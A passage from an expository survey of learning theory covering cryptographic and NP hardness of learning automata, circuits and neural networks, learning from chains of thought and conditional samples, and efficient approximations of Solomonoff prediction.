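A fast learner that needed only a few examples would have to solve the puzzle. Suppose it needed just 20. To solve a new puzzle, we could show the learner that puzzle with 20 positions and try all of the roughly one million combinations of labels. Given the correct labels, the learner would produce a rule that predicts most of the encoded solution. The code corrects the remaining errors, and we can quickly check whether the result solves the puzzle. In general, about log n examples can be labeled in only polynomially many ways, so an efficient learner that needed so few would give an efficient way to solve every such puzzle.

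This was the first proof from NP-hardness that a class of small circuits is hard to learn improperly, and it also works for uniform inputs. But the hardness is weaker than in the cryptographic results, because a modest increase in data makes the problem easy, whereas the cryptographic classes remain hard however many examples an efficient learner collects.

In the strongest version of the theorem, a learner with δn examples, for some constant δ, would need exponential time. That version assumed that the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds even for randomised algorithms, which is now known to be false. The general theorem still gives an almost equally strong bound under a randomised form of the Satisfiability Hypothesis, where a learner with n^0.99 examples would need time 2^Ω(n^0.99).

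### Cryptography from hard learning problems

In 1993, Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton proved a converse to the cryptographic hardness results. They showed that a class that is hard to learn on average can be used to build cryptography. "On average" means that the rule and the inputs come from known random sources, and that every efficient learner fails for a substantial share of the rules.

It is easy to compute the function that takes a rule's description and a list of inputs and returns the inputs with their labels. Anyone who could invert this function could find a rule that fits a given sample. By the counting bound, a rule that fits enough examples predicts well, so inverting the function would solve the learning problem. If the learning problem is hard on average, the function is therefore hard to invert, and a one-way function exists.

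If no efficient learner can predict a model's labels even slightly better than guessing, the function that maps the model's description to its labels is a pseudorandom generator. For example, a 20-state automaton takes about 193 bits to describe but can label thousands of strings. If no efficient observer could distinguish those labels from coin tosses, 193 random bits would have produced thousands of pseudorandom ones.

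Learning is therefore hard on average if and only if one-way functions exist. If they didn't exist, an efficient learner could learn most rules from any source it could simulate, although some rare rules might still be hard. Conversely, if randomly chosen automata were hard to learn from random strings, we could base cryptography on them.

### Random automata

Kearns and Valiant's automata contain a decryption key, and Daniely and Vardi's contain the seed of a pseudorandom generator. An automaton whose transitions and accepting states are chosen at random is not built around such a secret, and there is some evidence that it is easier to learn.

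Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin showed in 1973 that in a random automaton with n states, strings of length O(log n) are typically enough to tell all the states apart. A learner given the labels of all strings up to about this length can construct the automaton efficiently, and the number of such strings is only polynomial in n. But if an automaton accepts only a single long secret string, the short strings all have the same label and don't reveal the secret.

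Freund and colleagues proved in 1997 that a learner can learn a finite automaton without a complete list of short strings. In their setting, an adversary may choose the transitions, but each state accepts or rejects according to a coin toss. The automaton then reads random symbols, and the learner sees a label after each one.

*Random DFAs are Efficiently PAC Learnable* (Kontorovich, 2009) tried to extend this result to every source of strings, but its proof has a gap. The proof shows that a randomly drawn automaton has a reasonable chance of predicting the labels slightly better than guessing if the source was fixed before the coin tosses. It then uses boosting, which reweights each string according to its label, so the source is no longer fixed beforehand.

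The 1997 Abbadingo One competition tested how well people could learn automata in practice. Its organisers generated random automata with about 64, 128, 256 and 512 states and published labelled strings for each, with three different amounts of data per size. To solve a problem, an entrant had to label at least 99% of a set of new strings correctly. A 512-state automaton takes about 9,700 bits to describe, so searching through all of them was infeasible.

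One of the two winners, Rodney Price, used a method called state merging. It starts with a tree that has a separate state for every prefix of the example strings. It then merges pairs of states whose known continuations don't have conflicting labels, starting with the pairs that have the most matching labels. Each merge combines the evidence about two states, which makes later merges more reliable, but an early mistake can make later merges wrong. Entrants solved even some of the 512-state problems, though several of those with the least data remained unsolved when the competition ended. These results are good evidence about random automata of a few hundred states with short, random strings, but they can't show how the necessary time grows for much larger automata.

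Fish and Reyzin conjectured in 2017 that random automata are hard to PAC-learn. In *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata*, Giapitzakis, Fountoulakis and colleagues (2025) relate this conjecture to a 2010 result by Angluin and colleagues on statistical queries. In a statistical query, the learner asks for an average, such as the share of strings that start with 1 and have the label 1, and receives an approximate answer instead of individual examples. Angluin and colleagues proved that polynomially many such queries are not enough to predict a random automaton's labels even slightly better than guessing, if an adversary can choose the distribution of strings to suit the automaton. A random automaton very probably computes a parity on some collection of strings, and the adversary uses only those strings.

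Parity is hard for a learner that sees only approximate averages over examples, as in statistical queries, because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the averages give almost no information about which one is correct. Yet Gaussian elimination learns parity easily from individual examples with correct labels. Hardness for statistical queries therefore rules out many common methods, including some forms of gradient-based training, but not every efficient algorithm. Angluin and colleagues left open whether statistical queries can learn random automata from uniformly random strings.

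Giapitzakis and colleagues proved a hardness result for uniform strings, but for a different kind of random machine, called a semiautomaton. It has states and transitions, with no fixed start state and no accepting states. The learner must predict its final state from a random start state and a random string. In their construction, each symbol corresponds to a pair of states, and a coin toss decides whether the symbol swaps them or does nothing.

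After a long enough string, two such machines end in the same state barely more or less often than chance would predict. With N states and strings of length T, the difference from 1/N is at most

(1 − 1/(2N))^T.

For machines with 20 states and strings of about 1,200 symbols, chance alone would produce agreement 5% of the time, and the actual rate differs from this by less than 10⁻¹³. A learner can't reliably use averages to distinguish so many nearly unrelated machines, so it needs either more than polynomially many statistical queries or extremely precise answers.

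The construction needs an alphabet on the order of N³ ln N symbols, or about 24,000 for 20 states, whereas the Abbadingo automata read only 0s and 1s. It also depends on long strings, because a learner that could choose strings one symbol long would immediately see what each symbol does.

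## What do the results say about neural networks and language models?

Each unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to it. The simplest kind of unit outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold, so a single unit of this kind is a half-space. If small networks can express every rule in a hard class, no efficient algorithm can learn all small networks, because such an algorithm would also learn the hard class.

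### Two layers are enough

An algorithm can learn a single half-space efficiently using linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. But Klivans and Sherstov proved in *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* that if certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers, no efficient algorithm can learn ANDs of n^ε half-spaces on n bits, for any constant ε > 0.

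Their proof uses Regev's cipher, which hides each bit of a message in a learning-with-errors example. In the earlier example, the secret numbers were 3 and 5 and the modulus was 17, so the multipliers 4 and 7 gave a weighted sum of 13. In a simplified version of the cipher, Bob sends a 0 as the multipliers followed by a number close to the sum, such as 4, 7, 14. To send a 1, he adds 8, about half the modulus, to the last number, which gives 4, 7, 5 because 22 is 5 modulo 17.

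Alice receives three numbers a, b and c, and computes v = 3a + 5b − c. She reads the message as 0 if v is within 4 of a multiple of 17, and as 1 otherwise. For 4, 7 and 14, v is 33, which is close to the multiple 34, so she reads 0. For 4, 7 and 5, v is 42, which is about halfway between the multiples 34 and 51, so she reads 1.

Since v always lies between −16 and 128, only nine multiples of 17 matter, and each rules out one interval of values for a message of 1. To stay outside the interval from 30 to 38, for example, v must satisfy

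(v − 30)(v − 38) > 0.

The left side is 48 for v = 42 and −15 for v = 33. The message is 1 exactly when all nine conditions of this kind hold, so the decryption rule is an AND.

These conditions contain v², so they are not yet half-spaces. But v is a weighted sum of the input bits, so multiplying out the brackets gives a weighted sum of the bits and of products of two bits. Eve can calculate those products without the key and add them to her examples as extra inputs, as she did with the repeated squares in Kearns and Valiant's proof. Each condition then becomes a half-space, so an efficient learner for ANDs of half-spaces would break the cipher.

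An AND of half-spaces is a two-layer network with one unit for each half-space and an output unit that combines them. The result covers improper learning, so it applies to every efficient training method, including the common practice of training a much larger network than the data seems to need.

Later proofs need far fewer half-spaces. Tiegel (2026), in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, showed that in N dimensions, any number of half-spaces that grows faster than log log N is enough to make learning hard, if the lattice problems take exponential time even on a quantum computer. For two half-spaces, Tiegel reports no efficient algorithm that works for every source of inputs, and no good evidence that such an algorithm can't exist.

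### Encrypted messages and ordinary data

These theorems imply that every efficient training method fails for some combination of network and input source. In Klivans and Sherstov's proof, the network contains a decryption key, and the inputs are encrypted messages with products of their bits attached. The theorem gives no reason to expect training to fail on photographs or text, which are very different from these inputs.

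The hardness results rule out one explanation of why training succeeds. Training can't succeed just because a small network fits the data and there are enough examples to identify it. Encrypted messages meet both conditions, yet no efficient training method can learn to decrypt them if the cipher is secure. A better explanation must use some property of ordinary data, or of the rules behind it, that ciphers lack.

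### Learning from averages

Results about a particular training method can be more informative than results about all training methods. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight to reduce the average error on a batch of examples, so the adjustments depend on the data only through averages.

Kearns's statistical query model covers methods of this kind. In each query, the learner chooses a function h(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and a tolerance τ. It receives some number within τ of the true average of h. Averaging h over about 1/τ² random examples would give roughly the same accuracy.

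Suppose the rule is the parity of 10 hidden positions among 1,000 bits, and the inputs are uniformly random. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of positions. If we write the labels as +1 and −1, any query is the sum of a part that doesn't depend on the label and a part that is the label times some function g of the input. We can learn something about the hidden set from the answer only if the correlation between g and the hidden parity is larger than τ.

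The squares of g's correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, a fact Kushilevitz and Mansour used to learn decision trees. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation above τ. With τ = 1/1,000, which takes about a million examples per query, each query rules out at most a million sets. Ruling out nearly all the sets takes more than 10¹⁷ queries. Training a network with a million weights takes a million queries per step, so it would need more than 10¹¹ steps. Gaussian elimination needs only slightly more than 1,000 examples.

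The bound assumes that every answer may be wrong by τ in the least helpful direction, whereas the errors in real gradients come from random sampling. Giapitzakis and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Abbe and colleagues that gradient descent is exactly as powerful as statistical queries when it uses large batches or low-precision gradients. Outside those conditions, their power can differ. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) describes an artificial network designed solely to make gradient descent carry out Gaussian elimination. It also lists problems on which statistical query bounds wrongly predict how standard gradient methods perform.

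### Gradient descent on parity

On parity itself, ordinary networks behave much as the bound predicts. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak and colleagues (2022) trained several kinds of network on parities of k out of n bits. On small problems, the networks succeeded after about n^O(k) steps, close to the statistical query bound. Their accuracy stayed flat for a long time and then rose abruptly. The analysis shows that the networks were progressing gradually during the flat period, rather than searching at random until they found the right set. The average gradient slightly favours the k relevant bits from the start, and training amplifies this advantage long before it affects the error.

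The statistical query bound applies to a learner that must be able to learn every parity, so some particular parity might still be easy. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) rules this out for one type of network, trained by gradient descent with small random perturbations. For any fixed parity, the network's accuracy stays near chance unless the number of steps, or some other parameter, is exponential in the number of bits in the parity. The network could compute the parity with the right weights, but for almost all other weights the gradient is exponentially small, so it barely guides training.

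Gradient descent can also fail without getting trapped in a bad solution. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a tree-shaped model that can compute the parity of all n input bits. The model has no bad local minima, which are parameter settings that any small change makes worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere. But there is a setting at which the model has, in effect, learned half of the parity. Moving a small distance t from that setting reduces the error by at most on the order of t^(n/2). For n = 40 and t = 0.1, this is about 10⁻²⁰, which is far too small to detect during training.

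Correlated examples can remove the obstacle. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) considers inputs that form a random walk, each a small random change to the previous one. If training compares successive examples, gradient descent learns a parity of any fixed number of bits in a number of steps proportional to the input length. The random walk happens to produce pairs of inputs that differ in one bit and have different labels, which a learner with membership queries would ask for.

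### Watching a program run

A learner can also learn a hard class if it sees the steps behind each answer. Cohen (1998), in *Hardness Results for Learning First-Order Representations and Programming by Demonstration*, studied programs without loops or branches that apply a sequence of operations to a value and end with a yes-or-no test. The learner knows which operations are possible. Under assumptions like Kearns and Valiant's, no efficient algorithm can learn these programs from inputs and final answers alone, even when there are only three possible operations and one test.

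Cohen then gave the learner a trace, which records the value after every operation. If each operation is one of three, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible programs of 100 operations, but the trace lets the learner work out each step separately. For the first step, it tries the three operations and keeps one that turns every input into its recorded first value. It then does the same for each later step, which takes at most 300 trials on each example in total.

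Hiding a few bits of each recorded value makes the problem hard again. In Cohen's hard programs, each value consists of the original input, the number of steps so far, and the program's current position among a few alternatives. The input never changes and the step count goes up by one each time, so anyone could write these parts of the trace without knowing the program. Only the position depends on the secret, and for values of n bits it takes about log log n bits to record. (For n = 65,536, log₂ log₂ n is 4.) With those bits hidden, the learner could have produced the rest of the trace from the inputs and answers.

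Cohen also proved that with just two bits hidden, learning is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas. In 1998 there was little evidence about how hard that was, but the later results on DNF suggest it is hard. In both of Cohen's results about hidden bits, an adversary hides the bits that matter most. Hiding the same number of bits at random could do much less harm.

### Chains of thought

Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering, and developers train them on worked solutions. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) models this process as a fixed rule that reads the text so far and adds one symbol. The rule runs T times, and the last symbol is the answer.

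One of the simplest such rules is a single threshold unit that reads only the last d bits. Suppose a unit reads three bits, gives them the weights 1, −2 and 1, and writes 1 if the weighted sum is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. Starting from 101, it writes 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. A learner that sees this chain doesn't know the weights u, v and w or the threshold θ, but each step gives it an inequality that they must satisfy.

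| Last three bits | Next bit | What the learner can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | u + w ≥ θ |
| 011 | 0 | v + w < θ |
| 110 | 0 | u + v < θ |
| 100 | 1 | u ≥ θ |
| 001 | 1 | w ≥ θ |

These are all linear inequalities, so linear programming can find weights that satisfy them, and it can do the same for thousands of chains at once. A learner given only the input 101 and the final answer 1 would have a single condition that depends on four unknown bits.

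Joshi and colleagues proved that repeated threshold units can be learned efficiently from full chains for any d and T. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can learn these units from final answers alone, even improperly, if threshold circuits of some constant depth are hard to learn. That hardness follows from Kearns and Valiant's assumptions, the lattice assumption, the K-SAT assumption or the existence of suitable local generators. Final answers still contain enough information, since on the order of d²/ε of them determine a good rule, however long the chains are.

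The hardness proof shows how a repeated unit can imitate a circuit. In the 2025 version, the unit's size grew exponentially with the circuit's depth, so the proof worked only for circuits of constant depth. Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026) removed this limit in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* by carefully choosing when each gate's output appears in the chain.

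A circuit has a separate weight for every connection, but a repeated unit has only one list of weights, ordered by how many steps ago a bit appeared. If the outputs of four gates appear at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4, the connections from the first gate to the second and from the second to the third must both use the weight for "one step ago". If the outputs appear at steps 1, 2, 5 and 7 instead, the six gaps between them are all different, ranging from 1 to 6, so every connection gets its own weight. The unit writes 0 at the other steps. For s gates, a chain of about s² steps is always long enough for such a schedule.

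A single repeated unit can therefore imitate any small circuit, including one that computes a pseudorandom function. So if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn repeated units from final answers alone. The existence of one-way functions is a weaker assumption than the ones in the 2025 proof. The same units are still easy to learn from complete chains, so someone who could see the output of every gate in a decryption circuit could learn to decrypt.

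Magen and colleagues also trained a repeated unit to copy an image classifier. The original network had learned from 45,000 small photographs and classified 72.15% of test images correctly. The unit trained for about five minutes on records of the network's internal values for 4,000 images, then agreed with the network on 99.5% of test images. The experiment shows only that a fully visible computation is easy to copy, because the original network still had to learn the task from labelled photographs.

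### Parity with the steps shown

Intermediate steps also help gradient descent. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers trained only on final answers got a parity right 48% to 50% of the time for inputs of length 16 to 64, and 120,000 training steps didn't help. Transformers that learned to write out a chain of intermediate steps first were right every time, at lengths from 8 to 256. When the researchers erased the chain before the answer, accuracy fell back to about 50%. Models that never wrote a chain but were trained to predict the running result at each position solved the task in 15 of 18 runs.

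Intermediate steps help because they replace one large search with many small ones. A parity of 10 bits out of 1,000 has more than 10²³ candidates. If a chain of steps builds it up from two-bit parities, each of the first steps has only about 500,000 candidates, and gradient descent can find a two-bit parity fairly quickly.

A model that has learned a parity in this way doesn't always have to keep writing the steps. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses a method that removes the chain in log₂ k stages during training. For parities whose size is proportional to the input length, the final transformer gives the right answer without writing any steps, although no algorithm of the same general type could have learned the task from final answers alone with polynomially many examples and queries. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves a similar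 result for a one-layer transformer. In both cases, some setting of the transformer's weights computes the parity without a chain, and the steps were needed only to find those weights during training.

Giving a learner part of a solution can sometimes make a hard task learnable. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) uses a task in which each answer is a chain of three-bit parities, and each parity includes the previous result. Ordinary training fails to learn these parities when the number of worked examples is proportional to the chain's length. Reinforcement learning then fails too, because random attempts almost never produce a complete correct chain and earn a reward. If the learner starts from a solution that is correct up to the last step, one of the three bits is already supplied, so it only has to learn a two-bit parity, which it can do with the same amount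 of data.

### Correct steps from different sources

Real training sets often combine worked solutions from many sources. MathInstruct, a set of mathematics problems for training language models, draws on 13 collections. Some explain each step in words, and others give a program to run. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* that such mixtures can be hard to learn from even if every solution is correct and any one source would be easy to learn from alone.

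One of their proofs uses two ways of decrypting Regev's cipher. In the example with modulus 17, the first source checks that v lies outside each of the nine intervals around multiples of 17, and answers 1 if all the checks succeed. The second source checks whether v lies inside any of the intervals in between, and answers 1 if one check succeeds. The two sources always give the same answer.

Now suppose the first source explains only messages that decrypt to 1, and the second explains only messages that decrypt to 0. All of the first source's checks then succeed, and all of the second's fail. Every chain just repeats the final answer, so it is no more useful than the answer alone. If each source explained the other's messages, its checks would show which interval v was in, which would reveal a lot about the key, but the training set doesn't contain those chains.

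The result holds even if every training example is labeled with its source. The learner can then train one model per source and use each to write a chain for a new message. One of the two chains will very probably be correct, but the learner has no efficient way to tell which.

Joshi and colleagues also considered chains whose sources are chosen at random and not labeled. A small set of chains from any single source would be enough to learn from, but no efficient algorithm can learn from the unsorted mixture once the number of sources grows even slowly with the size of the problem. No efficient algorithm can sort the chains by source either, because that would make the learning problem easy. Like the result for two sources, these results assume that lattice problems are hard for quantum computers even with subexponential time, or that suitable local generators exist.

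Learning becomes efficient again if the learner can choose which problems to have explained. In each round, it picks a small batch of problems and receives chains for all of them from one source, which can change from round to round. It then uses boosting to combine what it learned in different rounds. The number of rounds needed to reach error ε grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, and the batch size doesn't depend on ε.

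Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that people often criticise worst-case theorems for not reflecting how hard learning is in practice. Nobody has shown that the sources in MathInstruct divide their problems in such an unhelpful way. The proofs do show that checking that each solution is correct does not guarantee a useful training set.

### Sampling from chosen prefixes

Like language models, hidden Markov models generate sequences one symbol at a time, but they are much simpler. A hidden Markov model has a fixed number of states and moves between them at random. It emits symbols that depend on its current state, and an observer sees only the symbols.

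A hidden Markov model with about 4n states can encode noisy parity. It emits n random bits while its state tracks the position, the latest bit and the running parity of the bits at a hidden set of positions. It then emits the final parity, flipped with probability 10%. So if noisy parity is hard to learn, no efficient algorithm can learn every hidden Markov model from sample sequences.

Learning becomes much easier if the learner can choose the beginning of a sequence and sample what comes next. To test whether the third position is in the hidden set, it supplies n bits that are all 0 except the third, and samples the next symbol 15 times. The noise is different each time, so the majority of the 15 samples is wrong in only about one in 30,000 tests. For 193 bits, the learner needs 2,895 samples and has less than a 1% chance of making any mistake. The earlier guessing method, which used random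 examples, needed about 680 million tries.

Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples*, extended this idea well beyond parity by generalising Angluin's L*. In their version of the L* table, each entry is the probability of the column's continuation after the row's prefix. In a hidden Markov model with s states, every row is a weighted average of s basic rows, one per state, so the table has low rank, meaning that a few rows determine all the others.

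Their algorithm learns any hidden Markov model efficiently if it can query exact probabilities. If it can only use samples, the model must satisfy a further condition. Liu and Moitra (2024) removed that condition in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, which gives an efficient algorithm for every low-rank model.

Some evidence suggests that modern language models have a similar structure. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built such tables from logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities for the next symbol, and found that the tables were close to low rank for a wide range of models. In a second paper that year, they gave an efficient algorithm that learns any model with this property from queries about its logits, even though such models can encode noisy parity. Someone who can query a language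 model may therefore be able to copy it efficiently when nobody could do so from its ordinary output. However, they measured only particular sets of prompts and responses, and the algorithm's guarantee depends on the same pattern holding more widely.

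## Can an ideal Bayesian predictor be approximated efficiently?

The learners discussed so far start from a limited class of rules, such as finite automata or small circuits. Solomonoff prediction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, assumes only that some computer program produced the data. It can learn any computable pattern from little data, but no algorithm can compute it exactly. Whether an efficient algorithm can approximate it depends on a cryptographic assumption, that one-way functions exist. If they do, some sequences are easy to generate, but no efficient algorithm can predict them. If they don't, a single efficient algorithm can predict most of the sequences that efficient programs generate.

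### Weighing every program

Suppose we feed coin tosses into a universal computer, one that can run any program, and let it treat the tosses as a program. M(x) is the probability that its output begins with the string x. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, write it as

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. (Longer versions of a program that has already printed x don't count again.) A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight. The predicted probability that x continues with a 1 is M(x1)/M(x). This is Bayes' rule, since a program drops out when its output conflicts with the data, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights.

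We can measure a predictor by its log loss. When it gives probability p to the symbol that occurs, it loses log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit for a 50–50 guess and 0 for a correct prediction made with certainty. Solomonoff prediction's total loss over a sequence x is log₂(1/M(x)). If a K-bit program prints x, then M(x) is at least 2^(−K), so the total loss is at most K bits, however long x is. The predictor can therefore give the true symbol a probability of 1/2 or less at most K times.

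A similar bound holds when the source involves chance. Let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program for a source μ. Define the error at each step as the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities of the possible next symbols. Solomonoff proved that the expected total error over an infinite sequence is at most K(μ) × ln 2. For a 1,000-bit program, this limit is about 693, so the expected error over the first million predictions averages less than 0.0007 per prediction.

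### Why no program can make these predictions

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no algorithm can match this guarantee. Given any prediction algorithm, we can build a sequence by repeatedly asking it for the probability of each possible next symbol and writing down one to which it gives at most 1/2. A short program generates this sequence, since it needs only the predictor's code and a few more instructions. But the predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol, so its total loss grows without limit.

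The same trick works against predictors with a time limit. A predictor that takes t steps per symbol fails on a sequence that takes only slightly more than t steps per symbol to generate. An efficient predictor therefore needs more time than its source, and the question is whether polynomially more is enough.

We can approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and adding the weight of each one that prints x. But a prediction is a ratio of two such numbers, so further computation can push it up or down. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) proves that no algorithm can approximate the predictions from below. An algorithm's estimates can eventually converge to the right prediction, but it can't determine when they are close.

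### Adding a time limit

A time limit makes the predictor computable. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and the time-bounded complexity Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints it within t steps. Similarly, we get a time-limited version of M by stopping the universal computer after t steps and counting only what it has printed by then.

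The guarantee hardly changes for fast sources. If a source has a d-bit program that runs within the time limit, the coin tosses begin with that program with probability 2^(−d). The time-limited M therefore gives every sequence at least 2^(−d) times its true probability, so its total log loss is at most d bits more than that of a predictor that knows the source.

Even with a time limit on the programs, the obvious way to compute M is slow, because it runs every program up to some length, and each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs.

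### A generator with a 128-bit seed

Suppose a pseudorandom generator turns a random 128-bit seed into 1,000 bits. A program for the output needs only the seed and the generator's code. If the code takes c bits, the ideal predictor loses at most about 128 + c bits in total. The generator is fast, so this bound also holds for the time-limited predictor.

To see where the 128 comes from, consider a predictor that is given the generator but not the seed. Each output bit rules out about half of the remaining seeds. After 128 bits, about one wrong seed is left on average, and after 140 bits, the chance that any wrong seed still fits the output is about 1 in 4,096. The predictor loses about one bit per symbol at first and almost nothing afterwards. The ideal predictor must also identify the generator, which can add as much as c bits to its loss.

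If the generator is secure, an efficient predictor loses about one bit per symbol, or about 1,000 bits over the whole sequence. No predictor can average a loss below 1,000 bits on real coin tosses, so one that did noticeably better on the generator's output would distinguish that output from coin tosses. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) proves that any efficiently computable model that fits the generator's output at least as well as a model of fair coin tosses must be almost identical to the coin-toss model.

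| Predictor | Approximate total loss on 1,000 bits |
|---|---|
| Ideal, with or without a time limit | At most 128 + c |
| Any efficient predictor without the seed | 1,000 |
| An efficient predictor with the seed built in | 0 |

A computer that tested a billion billion seeds every second would need almost 800 times the age of the universe to test them all.

The last row of the table shows that a good efficient predictor can exist even though nobody can find it, as with the decryption automata in Kearns and Valiant's proof.

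### Prediction without cryptography

Impagliazzo and Levin (1990), in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, concluded that "universal extrapolation" is possible if and only if one-way functions don't exist. They use the term to mean efficiently estimating the time-limited M for most sequences from any unknown source that an efficient program can sample.

One direction follows from the seed example. If one-way functions exist, so do secure pseudorandom generators and pseudorandom functions, and no efficient predictor can extrapolate their output.

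For the other direction, suppose one-way functions don't exist. Then every efficiently computable function is easy to invert for most of its outputs. One such function takes a string of coin tosses and returns what the universal computer prints within the time limit. An inverter can find tosses that would have produced an observed sequence. We could then keep the computer running and read off the next symbol.

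A single string of tosses might be atypical, however, and a Bayesian prediction must weight each possible program correctly. Impagliazzo and Levin therefore estimate what share of all strings of tosses would produce the sequence. If the share is one in 1,000, a random set of about 1,000 strings contains one such string on average, while a random set of 10 usually contains none. The inverter searches random sets of 2, 4, 8 strings and so on, and the size at which it first succeeds gives a rough estimate of M. A simple formula describes each set, so the search still only requires inverting an efficiently computable function. A more careful version makes the estimate as accurate as we like, and comparing the estimates for x0 and x1 gives the prediction.

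### Learning in Pessiland

Impagliazzo later used the name Pessiland for a hypothetical world in which some NP problems are hard on average but one-way functions don't exist. Nobody has ruled out that we live in it. The 1990 paper had left out the details of its proof, and Hirahara and Nanashima published the first complete proof in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023). They also showed that machine learning would work very well in Pessiland, and suggested calling it "Learnabilica" for that reason.

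They proved that each of the following tasks is possible on average, for rules or sources that an efficient random process picks, if and only if one-way functions don't exist:

- learning small circuits slightly better than by guessing, with membership queries and uniform inputs
- learning to imitate an unknown efficient source from samples
- agnostic learning from passive examples, in which the labels may not follow any rule exactly and the learner must do almost as well as the best possible rule.

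An efficient algorithm for the first task would rule out one-way functions, and so would lead to efficient algorithms for the other two. This is true even though the first task looks much easier, because the learner can ask questions and needs only a small advantage.

Universal extrapolation can be turned into an agnostic learner by sampling many possible labels and answering with the majority. A single sample can be less accurate, because universal extrapolation produces a random label with about the right probabilities rather than the most likely label. For example, if the label is 1 with probability 2/3 whatever the input, always answering 1 is right 2/3 of the time, but a single sample matches the true label only about (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9 of the time.

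The bound on the total loss also limits how many observations the predictor needs. If the source has a d-bit description, the excess loss over m rounds is at most about d bits, or d/m per round. Once m is on the order of d/(ε²δ), the predicted probabilities are within ε of the true ones in all but a fraction δ of the rounds. For d = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about a million rounds, ignoring constant factors.

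These algorithms may be slow for some sources, because their running time grows exponentially with computational depth. A string's depth is roughly the difference in length between its shortest description under a time limit and its shortest description without one. A deep string has a short program, but every short program for it takes very long to run. Efficient random processes rarely produce deep strings, because a process that takes t steps produces a string of depth above k + log₂ t with probability at most about 2^(−k). But a particular source could have a deep string built into it, and then the algorithms may be no better than trying every program.

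### Predicting every efficient source

*Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025, revised 2026) removes this exception under the stronger assumption that an efficient randomised algorithm can approximate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity for every string. For a string x of length n, the algorithm's output must lie between K(x) and Kᵗ(x) plus a term on the order of log n. Such an algorithm exists if NP problems are easy on average, meaning that an efficient algorithm never answers them wrongly and rarely fails to answer.

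The assumption is false if cryptography is secure. In the seed example, the generator's 1,000-bit output has a description of about 128 + c bits, while nearly every random string of that length needs almost 1,000. If c is well below 872, an algorithm that could estimate these lengths would recognise the generator's output.

If the assumption holds, one efficient algorithm predicts every source that has an s-bit program and runs for at most t steps. The table gives the number of rounds the algorithm needs to predict n-bit symbols to accuracy ε in all but a fraction δ of the rounds, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

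| Algorithm | Rounds | Rounds for s = 1,000, n = 1, ε = δ = 0.1 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know the number of rounds in advance | s × n² / (ε⁶δ⁵) | 10¹⁴ | Polynomial in t |
| Knows the number of rounds in advance | s / (ε²δ) | 10⁶ | t^O(1/δ) |
| Lower bound for any algorithm, even with unlimited time | s/ε² + s/δ | 110,000 | Any |

For a fixed δ, the second algorithm needs only a constant factor more rounds than the lower bound, so requiring polynomial time adds little to the amount of data needed. If cryptography were impossible, an efficient algorithm could find most of what the data determines.

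### An algorithm that matches every efficient predictor

Hirahara and Nanashima also describe a prediction algorithm that needs no assumption. A simple way to imitate the ideal predictor is to run random programs until one prints the observed history, and then see what it prints next. With a history of 1,000 bits, this could take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts. Their algorithm divides the history into blocks of a fixed length and gives each random program the finished blocks as input, so the program only has to reproduce the current, unfinished block. For blocks of 10 bits, this takes about a thousand attempts, up to a constant factor.

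The method works for exactly those sources that an efficient program can compress block by block. To compress a sequence in this way, we describe each block by a short, fast program that receives the earlier blocks as input. The source is compressible if the average total length of these descriptions exceeds its entropy by at most a small amount per symbol. (The entropy is the average loss of a predictor that knows the source.)

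Arithmetic coding, a standard method, turns an efficient predictor's probabilities into this kind of compression, with a code about as long as the predictor's total loss. Conversely, if short, fast programs can produce the next block from the earlier ones, random programs will produce it often enough for the algorithm to learn the right probabilities. By the theorem, then, a source has an efficient predictor if and only if it is compressible block by block, and in that case this algorithm predicts it too.

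The generator with the 128-bit seed shows why the blocks matter. Its whole output has a description of 128 + c bits. But if we divide the output into blocks of 10 bits, each block takes about 10 bits to describe, because a fast program can't use the earlier blocks to predict the next one. The total is about 1,000 bits, far above the entropy of 128 bits.

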